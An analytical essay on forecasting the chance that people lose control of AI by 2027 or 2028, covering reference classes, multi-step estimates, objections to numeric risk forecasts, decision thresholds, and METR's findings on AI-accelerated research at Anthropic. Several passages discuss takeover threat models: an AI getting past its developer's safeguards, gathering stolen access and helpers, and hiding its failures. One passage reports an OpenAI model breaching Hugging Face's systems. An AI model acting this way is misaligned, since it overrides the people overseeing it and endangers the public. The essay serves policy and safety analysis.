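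The probability the historical record supports depends almost entirely on the reference class, which here means the past years the forecaster counts. Laplace's rule of succession gives an event that has not happened in *n* periods a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) of happening in the next one. Counting about 300,000 years of human existence gives roughly 0.0003% for next year. Counting the 70 years since AI became a field of research gives 1.4%, and counting only the four years since ChatGPT gives 17%.

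*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) distinguishes yearly risks from risks that attach to a single event, such as the creation of a new kind of technology. If the danger comes from creating AI that can outwit people, there are no relevant past cases, and Laplace's rule gives a probability of one half, which only reflects the absence of data. Still, many people have wrongly predicted the end of the world. That record is a reason to ask for good evidence that this time is different, but it cannot justify a figure like 0.01% unless such AI is very unlikely to exist by the deadline.

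### Several steps in a row

Forecasters can also reach a low figure by multiplying the probabilities of the steps a takeover would require. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI capable of taking over exists well before the end of 2028, a 30% chance that it then tries, a 40% chance that it gets past its developer's safeguards, and a 40% chance that it defeats everyone else's efforts to stop it. None of these invented figures is very low, but their product is 0.48%.

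Real estimates built this way have often come out higher, partly because they cover longer periods. Hadshar reproduces the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimates for 2070. He gave a 65% chance that advanced AI systems able to plan and pursue goals would become feasible, 80% that people would have strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive, and 65% that some would then seek power in highly damaging ways. Multiplied together, these give about 14%. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which requires further steps, at 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%.

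A low product can also be misleading when one fact affects several factors. If the AI in the first example is a superintelligence, its chances of getting past the safeguards and of defeating everyone else might both be 90%. The product is then 2.4%, five times as high, with the same chances that the AI exists and that it tries. It is also not obvious which side's story has more steps. Another commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the worried position left out that group's first argument, which was that survival requires many things to go right. If people had to contain AI on 20 separate occasions, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 18%.

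In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates accounts for the uncertainty in each factor and gives a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Multiplying factors that could each be off by a large amount produces a lopsided spread of results, and Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Even if that is true, it doesn't make 1.6% the right forecast. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 30% chance that it is 15% also thinks the risk is probably tiny, but their overall probability of catastrophe is the weighted average, about 4.6%.

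### Slow institutions and seized control

A more concrete reason for doubt is the time it takes people to reorganise their work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument more fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet and argued that in safety-critical fields, widespread use lags decades behind invention.

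This is strong evidence against one kind of loss of control by 2028, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they cannot take them back. That would require armies, courts and power companies to change their procedures remarkably fast. It is also some evidence against a sudden intelligence explosion. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The mathematical results that impressed Christiano do not settle whether AI can do open-ended work, because a proof is relatively easy to check. But the reviewers judged particular agents in 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

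The usual reply is that an AI system trying to seize control doesn't need to wait for anyone to adopt it. Adoption is slow because customers, regulators and professions have to agree to it, but a system can break into a network without their agreement. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face's systems, for example, didn't need Hugging Face to adopt it. Automating AI research doesn't depend on adoption by hospitals or courts either, since it could happen inside a few companies that are eager to use their own products.

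Kapoor and colleagues describe the opposing view as a belief that superintelligence is so powerful that bottlenecks no longer matter, but an AI system might need only enough stolen access, money and human helpers to stop others from resisting. Still, holding power over a country takes much more than breaking into a computer. Soldiers, technicians and truck drivers can refuse to cooperate, and defenders have AI too. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect that people will voluntarily hand over little control to AI by 2028, but a weaker reason to dismiss the possibility that AI will seize power.

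### Whether early failures would prompt a response

Some of LEAP's forecasters thought that warning events would lead governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction on release, because the models had already been released. The suspension still shows that a government can act against a leading AI company, though limiting who may use a model is much easier than halting work on its successor.

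A major warning may not come in time. The median expert gives only a 16% chance that an AI event will kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031. If AI capable of a takeover arrives in 2027 or 2028, governments would probably have to act on smaller incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach. Irving warns in the title of his essay that people won't know the answers to the most important questions about AI until it is too late. Less capable systems will probably fail visibly, but the more capable ones that matter most may be better at hiding their failures.

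Even a clear warning pushes a forecast in both directions, because it is evidence of danger but also makes a slowdown more likely. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% without a slowdown and 1% with one, and gives a slowdown a 20% chance. The forecast is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%. After a serious incident, the forecaster doubles both risks but raises the chance of a slowdown to 60%, so the new forecast is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%. A forecaster who expects a vigorous response can therefore consider AI twice as dangerous as before and raise the forecast by only one percentage point.

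## The case against putting a number on it

Most worried researchers and sceptics assume that a probability of losing control is worth having, though they disagree about what it is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject that assumption for government policy. They don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise or as a guide for private companies, but they argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, which a bare probability doesn't provide. If two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for their evidence.

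They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past frequencies, a theory of the process, or personal judgement backed by a good record. They think all three fail for human extinction caused by AI, but they call this objection empirical and accept that better evidence could in theory answer it. The objection may be stronger or weaker for a loss of control by 2027 or 2028 than for extinction by 2100.

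### Past frequencies

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. But the driver belongs to many groups, such as people of the same age, in the same city or with the same car, and each group has a different accident rate. In general, the probability of an event depends on how the forecaster classifies it, and the data don't determine which classification to use. This is called the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect every major interpretation of probability, including degrees of belief. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case.

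Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the choice of data affects some estimates more than others. They suggest it might change an estimate of car accident risk by 20%. Laplace's rule gives estimates of next year's risk of losing control of AI that differ by a factor of about 50,000, depending on which years are counted. Forecasters have also tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

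A near deadline weakens only half of this objection. Forecasters can use relevant past cases, including years of measured progress, to judge whether AI will be able to do all AI research by mid-2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think people can usefully forecast AI milestones. But forecasters have no past cases for judging whether people would keep control of a superintelligence, whatever the deadline.

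### A theory of the process

A good theory can supply a probability for something nobody has seen. Scientists can extrapolate how often large asteroid impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI. Some researchers have used the brain's computing power to estimate how much human-level AI would need, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions far less reliable than those behind the asteroid calculations. The estimates also don't address loss of control.

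A reader of their essay commented that AI risk also differs from asteroid risk in having no natural baseline. For asteroids, the baseline is what would happen if people did nothing. But AI exists only if people build it, and companies make it more controllable in the ordinary course of improving their products. A short deadline helps, because "developers carry on as they are now" is a fairly definite assumption for one year but not for seventy.

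Theory can also set an upper limit on the probability, since AI cannot take control before it is capable of doing so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, rates trends in computing power among the more robust signals of AI progress, but warns that computing power is necessary for capability, not sufficient. A shortage of it could therefore justify a low forecast for 2027, but an abundance would not be enough to justify a high one.

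### Personal judgement

Without frequencies or a theory, forecasters must rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, not based on quantitative models.

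Narayanan and Kapoor give three reasons to doubt that a good record makes a forecaster trustworthy on AI risk. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI, forecasts for 2100 take too long to check, and no realistic record would be long enough to show that a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. To illustrate the third reason, they imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this person was worse than a forecaster without the flaw, even under the more sensitive of two common scoring methods.

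This last argument has little force against a forecast of 10%. Someone who gave 10% to each of fifty independent events would expect about five of them to happen. If the true chance of each was 1%, probably one or none would happen, and the exaggeration would be fairly obvious. Checking whether a forecast of 0.1% should have been 0.01% is much harder, so the argument weakens low forecasts more than high ones. A one-year forecast can also be checked soon. But it remains doubtful whether forecasting skill carries over, because fifty good forecasts about elections are not evidence that a person can predict what a superintelligence would do.

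### A range instead of a number

Someone who accepts these objections can still give a range. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, distinguishes two reasons for doing so. A person may have an exact degree of belief but be unable to measure it, which Levi calls imprecision. Or the evidence may not justify any exact degree of belief, which he calls indeterminacy. He argues that even a superhuman reasoner should not have an exact degree of belief in that case.

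The theory of imprecise probabilities represents a belief by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee whose members each hold an exact view that fits the evidence. If a coin has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses, every member puts the chance of heads at roughly 50%. If a coin has an unknown bias and nobody has tossed it, the members' estimates might range from 0 to 100%. A single number would be 50% for both coins and would hide how much less is known about the second.

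Each member of the committee updates their probability by Bayes' rule. If their probabilities of losing control run from 0.1% to 10%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves the range to between 0.3% and 25%. But a range from 0 to 100% stays the same, because the members at 0 and 100% never change their probabilities and the others still fill the range between them. Philosophers call this belief inertia. A person who considers every probability of losing control admissible therefore can't learn from any incident, however alarming, unless they rule out some numbers in advance.

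Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, objects that ranges can lead to foolish choices. Suppose your probability of rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%, and someone offers you two bets, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But each bet looks good at one end of your range and bad at the other. Many rules for choosing with ranges would therefore let you refuse both. Betting as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint, would avoid this, but you would then be relying on an exact probability again.

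Levi accepts that a rational person may use different probabilities in separate decisions. Other philosophers have proposed rules that work with ranges of probabilities and forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this in an erratum, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The example is still a useful warning to governments, which could reject several precautions one at a time even when the whole package is clearly worth having.

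### The cost-to-loss threshold

Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. On average it saves *p* × *L*, so it is worthwhile if

*p* > *C* / *L*

In an invented example, losing control of advanced AI by the end of 2028 would cause a loss of $10 trillion and has a probability between 0.1% and 10%. The costs below are also invented.

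| Precaution | Cost | Threshold *C*/*L* | Result for 0.1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security at AI companies | $1 billion | 0.01% | Worthwhile throughout the range |
| A pause in training more capable models | $100 billion | 1% | Open |
| Shutting down most AI data centres | $2 trillion | 20% | Not worthwhile anywhere in the range |

Someone who puts the probability of losing control at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 10% should agree to improve security and leave the data centres running. They disagree only about precautions that cost between $10 billion and $1 trillion. In Levi's theory, an option is admissible if it is best under at least one permitted probability, so a government may choose the pause or reject it. It can then apply a second test, such as choosing the option whose worst case is less bad, which favours the pause.

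Precautions don't always work, and one that removes only a fraction *e* of the risk has a higher threshold, *C* / (*e* × *L*). If security measures prevented one loss of control in twenty, their threshold would be 0.2% instead of 0.01%, and the decision whether to adopt them would also be open. Sarma and colleagues similarly observe that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a given action would change the probability. Finding out how well precautions work may therefore settle more decisions than narrowing the range would.

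### Whether refusing a number avoids a judgement

The threshold also supports the main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that neither acting nor waiting is neutral about the risk. A government that rejects the $100 billion pause because the risk is too speculative is acting as if the probability were below 1%, even if no official writes down a figure. A government could also reject the pause for other reasons, such as doubts about its legal powers or about who would pay.

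Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. If they are right, *e* is negative and no probability could justify a restriction. Their opposition would then depend on what restrictions do, and the unreliability of forecasts would add little to it. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, asks how anyone can be confident that restrictions would backfire when so much else is uncertain, and argues that policies should also work if the risk is high.

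Another reply is that numbers reveal disagreements that words can hide. People who put the risk of losing control next year at 10% and at 0.1% could both call it "unlikely", then be surprised to disagree about the pause. Lina Khan, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor use this story to show that people interpret the same number very differently. They say 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimist, which puts their own limit near 0.015%. But if Khan had only said "techno-optimistic", nobody would have noticed the disagreement. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts let people track who predicts AI progress accurately.

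Critics reply that a number lends authority to a guess. People tend to trust any figure more than a verbal judgement, because most probabilities they meet in daily life come from a sound method. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers turn back into vague fears. The headlines that reported Christiano's rough comparison as a flat 10% support this complaint. Publishing a range with its reasons would answer much of it, but would make forecasters harder to score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) argue in *Scoring Imprecise Credences* that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for ranges.

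### Very large losses

Critics of the forecasts often point out that if the loss includes everyone who might ever live, *L* becomes so large that almost any probability justifies almost any cost. If the loss were a million times larger than $10 trillion, for example, the threshold for shutting down the data centres would fall to 0.00002%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can defend nearly any precautionary spending by pointing to a remote catastrophe.

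This is a good objection to drastic measures based on tiny probabilities, but someone who puts the risk at 10% can justify such measures without an enormous *L*. At that probability, a loss of $10 trillion justifies spending up to $1 trillion to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications, so they dispute the estimate itself. If *L* really is enormous, it also matters a great deal whether a precaution could make another catastrophe more likely, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The decision then depends mainly on whether the precaution lowers the total risk.

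### Planning without agreed probabilities

Governments can also look for policies that do not depend on choosing a probability. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), the RAND researchers Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed a method for making decisions under deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Disputes about losing control of AI involve all three. The researchers expected people in disputes under deep uncertainty to choose the probabilities that best supported the policies they already wanted.

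*Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) describes a method for finding a robust policy, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios, people propose a policy, the computer searches for futures in which it fails, and people revise it. Robust policies are often adaptive. For climate change, the paper suggests a safety valve that keeps emissions falling but stops the cuts from becoming too expensive.

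Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for the early arrival of very capable AI without first agreeing on its probability, as defence planners do for a crisis over Taiwan. Their report recommends that safety and security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

A crude version of the method shows that probabilities are hard to leave out entirely. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the future that occurs. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, buying it unnecessarily has a regret of *C*, and failing to buy it when it is needed has a regret of *L* − *C*. Someone who minimises the largest possible regret buys the precaution whenever *C* is less than half of *L*, exactly as if they put the probability of the loss at 50%. They would shut down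 the data centres, which even a person who put the probability at 10% would reject. Considering more futures and more flexible policies makes the method less extreme, but planners still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and they leave out ones such as an alien invasion because they think them too improbable.

A short deadline is a bigger problem for this approach than for forecasting. Lempert and colleagues designed it for decisions whose effects unfold over decades, and people need time to observe the results of an adaptive policy and change course. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time if AI advances as fast as some company leaders expect. Only measures that take effect within months can help against a loss of control in 2027. The security repairs Christiano wants might be quick enough, but he estimates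 they could take up to a year.

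## How soon AI could be capable of taking control

The main uncertainty in forecasts for 2027 or 2028 is whether AI capable of taking control will exist by then. Disagreement about when it will arrive can therefore change these forecasts much more than forecasts for mid-century. Suppose two forecasters agree that if such AI arrived, people would have a 30% chance of losing control almost immediately. One gives it a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and, if it hasn't arrived, the same chance in each later year. The other puts that yearly chance at 13%. Their forecasts of losing control are 15% and about 4% by the end of 2027, but 30% and 29% by the end of 2050.

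In November 2026, several forecasters moved their predicted dates for highly capable AI much earlier. The biggest reason was a METR report on how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

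METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The published measurement behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

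When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the acceleration is measurement error.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

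METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns at the outset that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can debate the 1.9 figure because METR published the graph, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, and the case for an intelligence explosion depends much more on the 80% figure.

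METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models. One team member declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Such pressures could push the estimate either way, since fast progress impresses investors but alarms regulators.

Anthropic's own public figure was lower. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. The small difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because Anthropic made a doubling of progress one of its safety thresholds. In a separate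 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

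Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If each supplied half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3, given the uncertainty about METR's figures. But finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the work, so the work has to grow by the square of the speed-up:

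(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes ever more work. Cotra's final estimate is roughly 10, meaning that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because large teams waste effort.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close, but such reports are weak support. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind and considered it weak evidence about the risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up. Kwa (2026), also of METR, used the amount of code merged instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021 to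 2024. Kwa infers that researchers were more than twice as productive if the code is as good as it used to be, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay published before Anthropic announced its Mythos model, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of only about 1.6. These estimates measure slightly different things, but a rise from about 2 to about 10 within months would be extraordinary. Either the newest models help far more than the previous ones did, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

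### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Within a week of METR publishing its estimate, the AI Futures Project used it to forecast dates for two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. An AI could meet either definition without trying to take control, and a SAR might be very good at AI research but poor at politics or war. SAR matters because it could quickly build TED-AI and then something more capable.

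The group first worked out how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. METR's pace of 1.9 times normal is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. Adding this to the normal pace of 1 gives the group's figure of 1.7. The group says this is five months ahead of AI 2027, its 2025 scenario in which AI speeds up AI research until AI surpasses people.

It then dated SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of SAR |
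|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing amount of extra speed-up that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, at an exponential rate | Mid-2028 |
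| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that AI research feeds on itself | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only futures with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of these methods rely on data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Anthropic's staff overrate their models, or the index overstates the company's recent progress, several of the dates would move later. But most of the simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make the dates earlier.

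The full model simulates many futures, each with different assumptions about how AI affects research. The group did not change those assumptions, but discarded every future that did not match the speed-up of 1.7. The group expected few to match. Less than three months earlier, even in the version with the most aggressive assumptions, those of the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November was under 4%. The February date therefore comes from a small and unusual part of the model's range. Those futures may resemble the real one, or they may have reached 1.7 because of a wrong assumption. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because the speed-up usually grows faster than that in futures that reach 1.7 by November.

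After weighing everything, including the February date, all of the members thought SAR would probably arrive during 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. For illustration, suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown, and a 10% chance of TED-AI before 2028 if one happens. The middle of the members' range then falls from 50% to 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. That 38% includes cases where TED-AI arrives too late in 2027 to take over before 2028.

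### Responsive or unstable

The group's dates have moved back and forth since April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the post suggested reading the scenario as a fast case, around the 80th percentile. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than its earlier model had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By August 2026 Kokotajlo gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later all the members expected it in 2027. (These dates are for three different milestones, so only the general direction is comparable.)

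Forecasters can reasonably move their dates earlier after having moved them later. If the dates always moved later, anyone could predict the next revision, and the forecasters should already have made it. METR's finding also contradicted the assumption that had pushed the dates later, so a large revision was right if the finding is correct. But the episode does count against the group's earlier confidence. When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, a forecaster should suspect the model as well as change the date. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

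The new dates could easily move again because the group's revision depends heavily on METR's central estimate of Anthropic's pace. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old rate, at the low end of what METR finds plausible, and AI causes 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI is only 1.24. If the pace is 3 times the old rate and AI's share is the same, the speed-up is 2.6. The low figure is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

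Mowshowitz complains instead that people should have updated months ago. The AI companies had been saying that their research was speeding up, and six weeks before METR reported, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. In his later post on timelines, Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. But without a slowdown, he would be surprised not to see something close to a SAR by the end of 2028. Even such a one-year delay would remove most of the risk from a forecast of losing control in 2027, but much less from a forecast for 2028.

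### Other explanations for the acceleration

Pseudonymous commenters on the forum LessWrong have offered some of the best criticism of METR's interpretation. One of them, nostalgebraist, observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the most capable models as a group began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace of improvement roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and the field is not moving four times as fast as it did before 2024. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did.

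Evidence from the rest of the field gives some support for this. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is about what one would expect if much of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. METR could reply that it already allows for other causes in late 2025, and that AI's help is what keeps the pace high now. But OpenAI also kept up its faster pace after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much, so a sustained pace is not enough to show that AI is responsible. METR may have better evidence in the redacted material.

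Another possibility is that Anthropic made one large jump. When Mythos was new, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its results could be a fluke or come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future progress forward and could not continue at that rate. METR has since ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's unreleased models also make a single jump less plausible. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone fit a jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards, but that the unreleased ones do not.

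Progress may have jumped and then sped up by a smaller amount. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with Claude's help and found that it fits a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have sped up growth by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.7.

These objections weaken the case for an intelligence explosion more than the case for early dates. The simplest extrapolation from research taste still gives a SAR by the end of 2027, and it assumes only that the present pace continues, whatever caused it. The objections apply much more strongly to the February date, because the group got it by selecting futures in which AI causes a speed-up of 1.7.

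Davidson (2026) makes the same distinction in *Updates from METR report*. Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than before, but has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating. For that to happen, better AI must supply more research labour, the labour must increase the total research effort, and the effort must produce better AI, with enough gain in each round to make the next one faster. METR's report is strong evidence about the first step, the supply of labour. It also counts against some economists' view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would immediately cancel the benefit of extra labour, since labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress without additional growth in computing power. But Davidson thinks the shortage could still slow progress later, and that some new algorithms might work only in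 larger training runs.

Davidson is therefore less convinced of an explosion than Lifland and colleagues, who use his model as one of their methods. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, a pace he thinks people could not handle.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from 27 November, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) also asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's answer at about 20% and Kokotajlo's at more than 50%, though Erdil himself said 10% to 20% over the next three years.

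Erdil says that he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a software-only singularity. This is an intelligence explosion in which AI improves by many factors of ten with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. It might produce ten years of progress in six months, a twentyfold speedup. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely. METR's report doesn't settle the matter, because a doubling of the pace is far short of a twentyfold speedup, and the feedback loop behind the improvement could weaken anywhere in between.

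Kokotajlo considers it slightly more likely than not that AI will do all AI research in 2027, with 2028 and 2029 as the main alternatives. He then expects progress to accelerate, more likely than not by a lot, and the weaknesses of present systems to disappear fairly quickly. For example, today's models need far more data than a person does to learn something, but he expects the accelerated research to produce AI that learns flexibly from experience. The shortage of real-world data would then not be a permanent limit, provided the acceleration lasts long enough to remove it.

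Patel's summary adds that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, which is a stronger claim than Kokotajlo's opening statement supports. To illustrate with invented numbers, if full automation in 2027 has a 55% chance and great acceleration after it has a 70% chance, the chance of both is about 39%, and in some of those cases superintelligence would not arrive until 2028. Kokotajlo also said that people will probably lose control within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. That would be a forecast of more than 50%, but only if there is no serious slowdown.

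Erdil gives a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, though his median for full automation is 2040. If an explosion led quickly to full automation, that 20% would be two fifths of all the probability he puts on full automation before 2040, so he seems to expect either an explosion soon or a much longer wait. His odds of 1 to 4 are not far from Kokotajlo's, which are at least 1 to 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would take Erdil to 50%, and both men agree that the difference matters less than the lack of a workable plan. Even Erdil's figure is far above what LEAP's median expert implied by giving only about a 20% chance of general agreement by 2039 that artificial general intelligence exists. Christiano's one in three for superintelligence within a year is even further from the panel's view.

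### What could separate these views in 2027

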